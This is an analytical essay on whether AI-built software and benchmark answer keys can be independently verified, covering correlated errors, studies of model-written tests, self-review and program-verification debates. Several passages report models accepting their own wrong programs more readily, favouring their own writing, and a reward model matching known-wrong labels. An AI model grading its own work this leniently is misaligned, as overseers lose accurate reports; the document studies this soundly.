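An author who has never seen a model can still make the same mistakes as the model. Finding out how often this happens requires comparing their errors. Software engineers made similar comparisons between programs in the 1980s, because they hoped that programs written by different people could be used to find each other's faults.

### Programs written separately to one specification

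One way to protect a critical system is to have several people write the same program separately, run all the versions and use the answer most of them give. The protection depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written to one specification. According to Ghanem, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

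Eckhardt and Lee's mathematical model, on which Ghanem's formula for undetected flaws is based, explains how this can happen even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), takes the place of the covariance in Ghanem's formula. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

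Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and nowhere else. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If the programs failed independently across all inputs, two of them would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. In fact they fail together on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

Littlewood and Miller later showed theoretically that authors who have to use different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Ghanem also cites two preprints from 2026 that report repeats of Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, in which the agents often failed together.

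Applying these results to answer keys requires some care, because two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong outputs, which wouldn't count as a shared error. Hard inputs alone can also make two programs fail together, so coinciding failures don't prove that their authors learned from the same material.

Ghanem proposes a measure that deals with part of this problem. It compares how often a verifier misses two kinds of flaw:

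ρ = (miss rate on the builder's own flaws) / (miss rate on flaws from elsewhere)

If ρ is 1, the verifier misses the builder's flaws as often as it misses other authors' flaws, and if ρ is 2, it misses the builder's flaws twice as often. Calculating ρ requires both kinds of flaw, but most experiments on tests written by models include only one.

### Tests written after the code

If a model writes a faulty program and then writes tests for it, the tests may treat the fault as correct behaviour. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often such tests miss the fault.

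The researchers had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in three public collections of Python problems. They discarded correct solutions, programs that crashed and programs that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task that still had a faulty program, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so most of the remaining faults were hard to notice.

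The models then wrote tests in two settings. In one, the conversation contained the task and the faulty program, presented as the model's own earlier answer. In the other, a new conversation contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models did worse when they wrote the tests after the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

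Another comparison suggests that the models were copying the code's behaviour into their tests. Adding the faulty program to the description lowered detection by 13 points on average, and then removing the description lowered it by only another 2 points. The models apparently made little use of the description once they had the code.

A test consists of an input and an expected result, and the expected results seem to have been the problem. Tests written from the description alone often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the other tests, but still detected more faults. The number of tests and the share of the code they ran do not explain the difference. Suppose a function should round 2.5 up to 3 but returns 2. A tester who has read the code may well test 2.5 but record 2 as the expected result. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly, so this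 explanation remains an inference.

Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question their own draft didn't help. Questioning the draft nearly doubled the number of tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, but those tests still found fewer faults than the ones it wrote from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than a full description accompanied by the faulty code.

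Starting a new conversation therefore removes one source of shared errors, but the same model could still misread the task in the same way. The tests written from descriptions still missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to detect. All the faults also came from language models, so ρ can't be calculated without a miss rate for faults made by people.

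### Tests written by coding agents

Stronger models working on real software also write unreliable tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduced BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of requests from 140 Python projects. In each chain, a coding agent gets 20 requests in a row on the same project. Hidden tests, mostly taken from the projects' developers, grade the code after each request, but the agent is never shown the results.

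The agents ran some tests before 97% of their submissions. The hidden tests for the request failed 8.6% of all submissions and 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run, so a passing run was almost no evidence that the agent had completed the request correctly. The 8.3% figure includes runs of the project's existing tests as well as tests the agents wrote.

A smaller experiment covered only self-written tests. Four models each wrote eight test suites for one request in each project, using only the request's text. Cuadron and Gupta ran the suites on the developers' correct program and also on the model's own wrong program for that request, where one existed.

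| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed the model's wrong program (95% interval) | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1–29%) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (43–93%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23–78%) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67–98%) | 20 |

The two percentages have to be read together, because a suite that fails every program catches all the wrong ones. GLM-5.2's suites caught the most wrong programs, but they also failed the correct program 58% of the time. GPT-5.6's suites failed the correct program more often than they failed the wrong ones.

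Fable 5's results are consistent with its tests and programs sharing misreadings of the request. Its test suites rejected the developers' correct program 44% of the time, but rejected its own wrong programs only 13% of the time. However, the 13% figure comes from just seven projects, while the 44% figure covers many more. Depending on the model, 11% to 24% of suites couldn't run, which may explain some of the rejections of correct code. The experiment shows that the models' own suites often reject correct programs, but it's too small to measure how often they share a program's errors.

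### A verifier with a fresh start

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, report an experiment from October 2026 that compares the tests of the model that built a program with those of a separate verifier. They registered the models, budgets and two hypotheses before running it. The first hypothesis was that a verifier in a new conversation would detect more faults than the builder's tests. The second was that a verifier from another company would detect a different number of faults than one from the builder's company.

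The experiment used three small services, each with a specification of ten requirements. The researchers wrote one for documents and payments. To avoid testing only their own ideas, they had two models outside the comparison write the others, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. Together, the services had 46 seeded faults, small errors deliberately added to a correct program.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either another copy of Sonnet 5.5, in a new conversation, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The verifier wrote tests from the specification alone, with the program in view, or both ways in turn. The table gives the average share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

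| Who wrote the tests | Documents (14 faults) | Booking (17) | Loans (15) | All (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, program in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, both in turn | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, both in turn | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

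The registered comparison was between the builder's tests and those of the same-model verifier that worked both ways. The verifier detected 11 of the faults more often, the builder detected one more often, and they tied on the other 34. If each were equally likely to have the higher detection rate on any fault that wasn't a tie, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time, which is the reported p-value of 0.006.

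The builder's tests mostly missed interactions between requirements. In the documents service, for example, a key that prevents duplicate payments should stay with the user across logins. The builder's program handled this correctly, but its tests never checked it. One seeded fault tied the key to a single login session, and a similar fault affected how users page through lists. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the verifier detected them in 6 of 10 chances.

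#### False alarms

Depending on the setting, 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests rejected correct behaviour, an error known as a *false oracle*. Most of these tests required something the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded.

The first count had been much higher, 7% to 11%, because of a mistake in the researchers' software. The software ran certain tests without supplying their inputs, so every program failed them. One builder correctly identified this problem when it received the failed tests, and left its program unchanged. Sion and April excluded these tests from the registered comparison. When they later reran them properly, the split became 11 to 0.

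Even a low rate of false oracles matters if a single failed test blocks a program. With the software mistake corrected, tests from the same-model verifier that worked both ways would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. This isn't surprising for a large suite, because if 0.7% of tests are wrong at random, a suite of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test.

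#### What so small a study supports

The result is good evidence that the builder's tests were incomplete in two of these services, but weaker evidence about other software. Seven of the 11 faults that favoured the verifier came from the booking service and four from the documents service. In the loans service, the builder and the same-model verifier found the same 14 of 15 faults every time. Related faults, such as the two involving login sessions, aren't fully independent evidence, so the p-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

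The advantage may also come from extra work. The same-model verifier that worked both ways used about 126,000 additional tokens (pieces of text) per build. It also saw altered programs that its first tests had failed to reject, and could add tests to catch them. The builder didn't get a comparable second round of testing. To isolate the effect of a new conversation, the researchers would have had to give the builder that second round in its original conversation.

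A more basic limitation is that every program the builder wrote was correct. The builder made no misreading that the verifier could share, so all the faults had to be seeded. The study therefore measures how often the verifier misses flaws that the builder didn't make, while Konstantinou and colleagues' study covers flaws that language models made. Neither study provides enough data to calculate ρ alone, and their tasks and models are too different to combine the results.

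This also explains why seeing the program lowered detection in the earlier study, while Sion and April's verifier did slightly better with the program in view than with only the specification. A correct program contains no mistake for the verifier to copy, and it can help the verifier choose which details to test.

GPT-5.5, the verifier from another company, detected fewer faults than the same-model verifier, with a split of 13 to 0 in favor of the same-model verifier (p = 0.0005). This doesn't show that using a different company's model is useless, because GPT-5.5 may be worse at writing tests and used only a little over half as many tokens. A different model should help most when the builder misunderstands something, which never happened in this experiment.

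The verifiers that started from the specification also helped by asking about gaps in it. The researchers had deliberately left five points in the documents service undecided, and the same-model verifier often asked about some of them, including whether matching should ignore capitalisation for letters outside the English alphabet. The builder never asked about any of the five. Such questions let a person decide what the software should do before a model chooses for them.

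### Models that fail on the same tasks

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. A useful measure has to subtract this expected agreement, which is 82% for two models that are each right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One common formula is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which gives 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

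Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues developed a measure of how often models make the same mistakes, adjusted for chance agreement. They found that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable, and argued that this makes it riskier to have one model supervise another. If that trend continues, a test suite or answer key written by one leading model will be less independent of other leading models than its separate authorship suggests.

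BOBA-Bench provides a similar comparison for programming. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of the 280 chains, and all ten completed 46. If each model had failed independently at its own rate, each group would be expected to contain fewer than one chain. When two models failed the same chain, their first failures came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4% if the positions were unrelated. The formula above gives a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.41.

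Much of this agreement may arise because some requests are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Faulty hidden tests would also produce agreement. Cuadron and Gupta used Claude Fable 5.1 to investigate failures that another model had flagged as suspicious or couldn't explain. It attributed 795 of the benchmark's 4,787 failures (17%) to the hidden tests. No person checked these attributions.

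In one case, several models clearly made the same mistake. A request for Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, was for markers that register a new command, some of which also work alone. The next request was for the markers to work in combination, and it didn't mention single markers. Because the markers had only just been added, GPT-5.6 concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and made single markers stop working. Its own checks passed, but they covered only the combined form. Four other models failed the same two hidden tests, and the remaining five completed the request.

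A check written by GPT-5.6 would probably have passed the other four models' mistake, but one written by any of the five successful models might have caught it. Whether a verifier from another company is independent therefore depends on which model it is and what it checks.

#### Reviewing one's own programs

Cuadron and Gupta also had each of the ten models review programs by all ten, including its own. Each reviewer judged 109 wrong programs from each author, along with a correct program by the same author for each request. The files contained no information about who had written them. Reviewers could write and run tests before deciding.

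Three OpenAI models were much more lenient with their own programs.

| | Reviewer's own programs | Other models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Correct programs rejected | 14–34% | 45–61% |

These figures are close to the comparison that ρ requires. Each of the three models accepted its own wrong programs about 1.6 to 2 times as often as it accepted other models' wrong programs. The ratio could be higher if the comparison used people's mistakes, because the other models' errors may also resemble the reviewer's.

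But the reviewers accepted more of their own correct programs too, so they weren't just overlooking their own errors. They may have interpreted the request the same way when reviewing as when programming, or preferred a familiar style. Ghanem cites research by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised and favoured their own writing. Under either explanation, a model that scores its own work will accept more of its wrong programs.

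The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of those written by other models, but four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference. Using another model did not make the reviews reliable either. The most successful reviewer rejected the wrong program and accepted its correct counterpart in only 19% of pairs. Tests the reviewers wrote distinguished the two programs in at most 13% of pairs.

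### Agreement with labels known to be wrong

Teachers who suspect that one pupil has copied from another look at the wrong answers the two share, because shared right answers may only mean that both know the subject. Wrong labels in a benchmark can be used in a similar way. The simplest explanation for a model matching a correct label is that it can answer the question, but if it keeps matching wrong labels, something else must connect it to the benchmark.

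To use this test, researchers need a list of wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a way to find likely ones from the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question at the same time. In the version used here, the probability that a model's answer matches the label is

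P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ability increases, and a controls how steeply it rises. The constant c is the probability of a match for a very weak model, and d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one.

On a sound question, strong models nearly always match the label, so d should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, models become less likely to match it as they improve. The method therefore fits the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flags the question if d = 0 fits better.

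The researchers applied this to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Some questions had factual answers, and others asked which of several responses to a request was best. A few of the labels for the best response were plainly wrong. For example, one response labeled best, about business etiquette in Japan, claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Of the 200 questions the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, excluding questions that were a matter of taste. This figure relies on GPT-5.4, which classified each label as right or wrong using the judgments of several strong models. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing its answers barely changed the ranking, but other models could make the same mistakes.

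#### One reward model that matched the errors

The 114 models included six *reward models*, which developers use during training to score other models' responses. On the preference questions with flagged labels, one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, chose the labelled answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

The comparison with other reward models matters more than the comparison with guessing. The method flags labels that strong models reject, so some of the low agreement comes from the selection itself. But all six reward models were tested on labels selected this way, and only one stood out.

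If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that matches 78% of those wrong labels gains 3.9 percentage points from them, while one that matches 38% gains 1.9. The 2-point difference could change a close ranking even if both models did equally well on the correctly labeled questions.

High agreement with wrong labels shows that the errors are dependent, but not why. Skywork trained its model on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check this directly because Skywork hasn't released the training data. Skywork might also have kept the versions of the model or training data that did best on those benchmarks. Or the model may have learned a rule that also produced the wrong labels, such as preferring a shorter answer.

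New questions could help distinguish between these explanations. If researchers wrote unpublished questions and labelled them using the same faulty rule, a model that had learned the rule would still tend to match the labels, while a model that had only memorised the published questions would lose its advantage. The same uncertainty arises when a model passes one of SWE-bench's narrow tests.

A match on a question with two options could also be luck, so an evaluator would need many such questions and several comparable models.

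A low rate of agreement with flagged labels is less informative than a high one, because the search, like one-sided repair, misses errors that strong models share with the benchmark. Before fitting the curves, the researchers also removed 1,685 questions on which every generative model (all but the six reward models) gave the same answer. Most of those answers matched the label, and any errors shared by all the models would be among them. To find those errors, experts would have to check a random sample, as in the physics benchmarks.

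## Whether judging a specification is easier than judging an answer

Checking a specification for errors also takes work, so moving judgment to the specification helps only if the specification is easier to judge than the answers, or if judging it once replaces judging many answers.

### The case for moving judgment

A mathematical statement can be far shorter than its proof. The odd order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, and textbooks define "solvable" in a few lines. According to *Mechanical Mathematicians*, a collaboration needed six years to formalise the proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Miranda made the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem, but admits that translating a theorem into Lean is hard and considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

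Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes a similar case for software in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He argues that specifying a program is easier than writing a fast version of it. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, the slow program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in increasing order. It would be too slow for long lists, but it would never lose an item, so it avoids the mistake in the sorting rule that accepted an empty list.

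The author can also write the specification before any answer exists, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence it. De Moura values formal specifications partly because they define correctness independently of the AI that wrote the code. But an author writing that early can't foresee every good answer. Many of SWE-bench's tests rejected fixes that a programmer would have accepted after reading the code.

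De Moura also argues that anyone can audit a public specification. This works better for theorems than for answer keys, because publishing a theorem's statement doesn't give away its proof. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private to avoid giving away the answers, which also means that few outsiders can look for its errors.

Finally, one specification can score many models. If preparing and checking a specification takes s hours, and judging one answer without it takes a hours, the specification saves time once there are more than s/a answers. If a specialist spends three hours on the specification and would need an hour to judge each answer, it saves time from the fourth answer on. With 20 models and four attempts each, it saves 77 hours. But a mistake in the specification can affect all 80 marks, whereas a specialist who judges each answer separately is more likely to make scattered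 mistakes.

### The dispute over program verification

Long before language models, computer scientists had a similar argument about program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates Alan Turing's proof for a small program to 1948. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that such proofs would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics.

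De Millo and colleagues argued mainly that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. Colleagues find mistakes by reading the proof, restating it in their own terms and using the result elsewhere. Even so, the error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, which nobody would read or discuss with a friend.

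They also objected to the specifications themselves. A program's requirements start out informal, so the step to a formal specification must be informal too. And specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Such specifications can also change daily or even hourly, so someone who has judged one may soon have to judge it again.

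De Millo and colleagues also anticipated the problem of independence, arguing that a proof that a program matches its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it to fit the specification or change the specification to fit what they have learned from the program. De Millo and colleagues thought this was a normal way to design software, but it means the two are no longer separate standards to check against each other.

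De Moura sees an advantage in the same process, because a failed proof can reveal a wrong assumption in the specification. A revision improves the specification if the programmer has gone back to the original requirement and found that the specification misstated it, but weakening the specification until the program passes only removes the evidence of a problem. The same applies when an evaluator changes an answer key after a model's answer differs from it.

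The 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues persuaded some practitioners. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager at a services company, thanked the journal for explaining why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. A later comment on another reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor* (1979), complains that De Millo and colleagues offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic view of it. According to the comment, only the most naive supporters of verification held that view, though there were quite a few of them.

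The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which causes a physical machine to do something. Mathematicians can prove facts about an algorithm, but learning how a machine will behave requires observation. Fetzer concluded that program verification couldn't guarantee a program's performance even in theory.

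Many computer scientists were furious. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Barwise (1989) was more conciliatory. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, he argued that proofs about programs concern a mathematical model of the computer, just as proofs in physics concern a model of the world. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but there can be good evidence that it does, and the models of computers are better than most. Fetzer's position was closer to this than the dispute suggests. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

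Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is trivially true, the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is literally possible, but also that a successful verification can mean very little, since every program meets a specification that demands nothing.

Fetzer's gap usually matters less for scoring language models than the gaps De Millo and colleagues identified. A theorem about numbers involves no physical machine except the one that runs the checker. Software runs on a processor that may misbehave, but the benchmark audits have found far more problems in what the specifications required.

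### What a reader still has to check

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, answers the argument about unread proofs by separating two questions. The first is whether the proof follows the rules of the logic. A computer can check this, and a reader can gain confidence in the result by studying the checking program, which is simple and much shorter than most of the proofs it checks. Other people can also write their own checkers and run them on the same proof, which restores the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought was impossible. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, likewise accept that proof is a social activity but see no conflict with formal verification.

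Pollack's second question is which theorem the proof establishes. He argues that no machine can answer this, because it involves comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. The reader has to understand the logic and read the formal statement, any unproved assumptions, and every definition on which the statement directly or indirectly depends. The reader can skip the proof's intermediate results, but must trust the software that displays the statement, assumptions and definitions. A checker stores a formula in a different form from the text on the screen, so a misleading display could hide a mistake.

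Judging a specification can consist mostly of reading the definitions it relies on. De Moura describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude then proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input smaller than one gibibyte. The theorem fits on three lines, but two functions that left their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the library makes anything smaller. To find that out, a reader would have to run the code or study the definitions of its compression and decompression functions, which are the program itself. The Lean version had passed zlib's existing tests, which supplied some of the assurance that the theorem didn't.

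Pollack thinks judging the formal statement is no harder than the corresponding part of reading an ordinary proof. Mathematicians disagree about how hard that is. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Jeremy Avigad's view that sufficiently skilled and motivated mathematicians can generally agree that a formal claim expresses a theorem. They also quote the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought the main difficulty in checking a proof usually came from inadequate definitions. He wrote that readers are more troubled by not knowing what an author means than by doubting whether what the author means is correct.

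Both views fit the evidence from Lean benchmarks, where skilled people settled many disputed translations but also missed errors in statements only a few lines long. A short statement takes less time to read, but each symbol matters more. An expert may notice a mistake on page 90 of a proof because page 91 no longer makes sense, whereas a three-line theorem that is missing an assumption may still look correct.

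### From a theorem to a summary

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what every term means. Someone who knows Lean can compare the theorem's formal statement with the English one in minutes, without reading the proof.

"The summary is accurate" is an even shorter requirement, but a computer can't apply it by fixed rules as it stands. Suppose a model has to summarise a 20-page bridge inspection report in 150 words. Before anyone can mark the summary mechanically, someone has to decide which claims the report supports, how much rounding is acceptable and which omissions would mislead. A summary that leaves out the one cracked beam might contain only true sentences, yet the inspector and the bridge's owner could disagree about whether it was accurate.

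A full list of acceptable and unacceptable claims could be longer than the report and would be useless for any other report. A person judging the summary directly might have to check only ten claims against the original. If the list takes ten hours to write and each summary takes 15 minutes to judge, the list saves time only after 40 summaries of the same report. Even then, a model may word a claim in a way the list's author didn't foresee, and someone has to decide whether it matches the list.

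The evaluator could replace the requirement for an accurate summary with a question that has a short answer, such as how many beams the inspector found cracked. That makes answers easy to mark and the answer key easy to judge. But a model could answer correctly and still write a misleading summary, so instead of defining accuracy, the evaluator has to judge how well the question tests summarising.

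Much ordinary software is more like the summary than the theorem. Most programs have never had a formal specification, and often the code is the only complete record of what a program is supposed to do. For some requirements, judging the result is clearly easier than judging a specification. Proving which of two programs will run faster on a modern processor is extremely hard, but anyone can time them. De Millo and colleagues give the example of SYNCHEM, a program for synthesising organic chemicals. It works if it synthesises the chemical, but they doubted that anyone could turn that standard into a formal specification.

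Miranda is more optimistic, and suspects that mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. Even if he is right, the specification might be long, and people might disagree about it. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a medical device or a voting system reflects values as well as logic, and that someone has to decide what counts as correct. Publishing the specification lets others see that decision and object to it, which is useful even when it doesn't settle the disagreement.

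### The regress objection

If a specification needs judging, so does that judgment, and so on without end. De Millo and colleagues begin their paper with a version of this problem from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matched a vague intuition of it, and answered that intuition is the final authority.

Pollack finds the same regress in computers. A proof checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Verifying those would produce another proof too long to read, which would need its own trusted checker. Pollack had hoped that belief in a machine-checked proof could rest on exactly the same basis as belief in an ordinary one, but he concedes that, because of this regress, it can't. He points out, though, that people reading an ordinary proof also rely on their memory and nervous system without verifying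 them first. And when unrelated computers give the same result, a fault in one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement.

#### Alston's epistemic circularity

The philosopher William Alston studied a related problem in his 1986 paper *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose someone argues that eyesight is reliable by listing times when they seemed to see something, such as a cup or a dog, and it was there. They know it was there only from looking. Alston called an argument for the reliability of a source of belief epistemically circular when a person has to rely on that source to accept the premises. The eyesight argument isn't circular in the usual logical sense, because its conclusion doesn't appear among its premises.

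Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if eyesight is in fact reliable, because people can be justified in believing that there is a cup without first proving that their eyes work. But a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball in the same way, by using the ball to check its own past predictions.

A benchmark score measures how many of a model's answers match an answer key. If the evaluator got the key from the model being scored, the model will score 100% whether its answers are right or wrong. If a historian wrote the key from archives, the evaluator relies on the historian's judgment, which may also be mistaken. But the evaluator can accept that key without trusting the model, so the argument for the model's accuracy isn't epistemically circular.

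Some answer keys fall between these cases because a related model wrote them, or a person who used the scored model to look things up. The evaluator then relies on the model for only some answers, and the score is weak evidence about those.

#### Collins's experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a different circle in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and other physicists built detectors that found nothing. To decide who was right, they had to know which detectors worked. A working detector would find gravitational waves if there were any strong enough to detect, but the physicists disagreed about whether there were any. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone couldn't end it, and that scientists also relied on factors like reputation and persuasion.

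Collins contrasted this with building a laser, where everyone could see whether the finished device worked. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin disputed Collins's account of the detectors and argued that physicists had rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. They had tested detectors with artificial pulses, for instance, and found problems in Weber's analysis. Collins replied that using artificial pulses assumes they resemble the real waves closely enough.

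Evaluators can face the same circle when strong models keep contradicting an answer key. If the models are good, the disagreement suggests that the key is wrong, but the key was supposed to show whether the models are good. Many questions can be settled without relying on either. In the physics question about four stars, the official answer was negative, and anyone who knows the formula can confirm that it never produces a negative number. A dispute over whether a summary is misleading is closer to the gravitational-wave case, because the reviewers' verdict may depend on the view of accuracy in dispute.

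#### Whether the regress is vicious

A regress is vicious if nobody can take the first step without completing all the later ones. This regress would be vicious if nobody could rely on a judgment before proving it sound. But that rule would also prevent anyone from judging answers directly, so it can't show that judging specifications is worse. Alston's example of the cup also suggests that the rule is too strict. Someone can notice that a sorted list has lost an item without a theory of why people are good at noticing this.

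The remaining practical question is how many errors each further check removes. Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 2% of the answers wrong, and a second reviewer who catches 80% of the rest leaves 0.4%. The second review removes no more errors if both reviewers always miss the same ones.

If the model being scored gives the answer key a second review, the key can improve while the score becomes less accurate. The model can point out errors where it disagrees with the key, but not errors it shares, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that raise its score.
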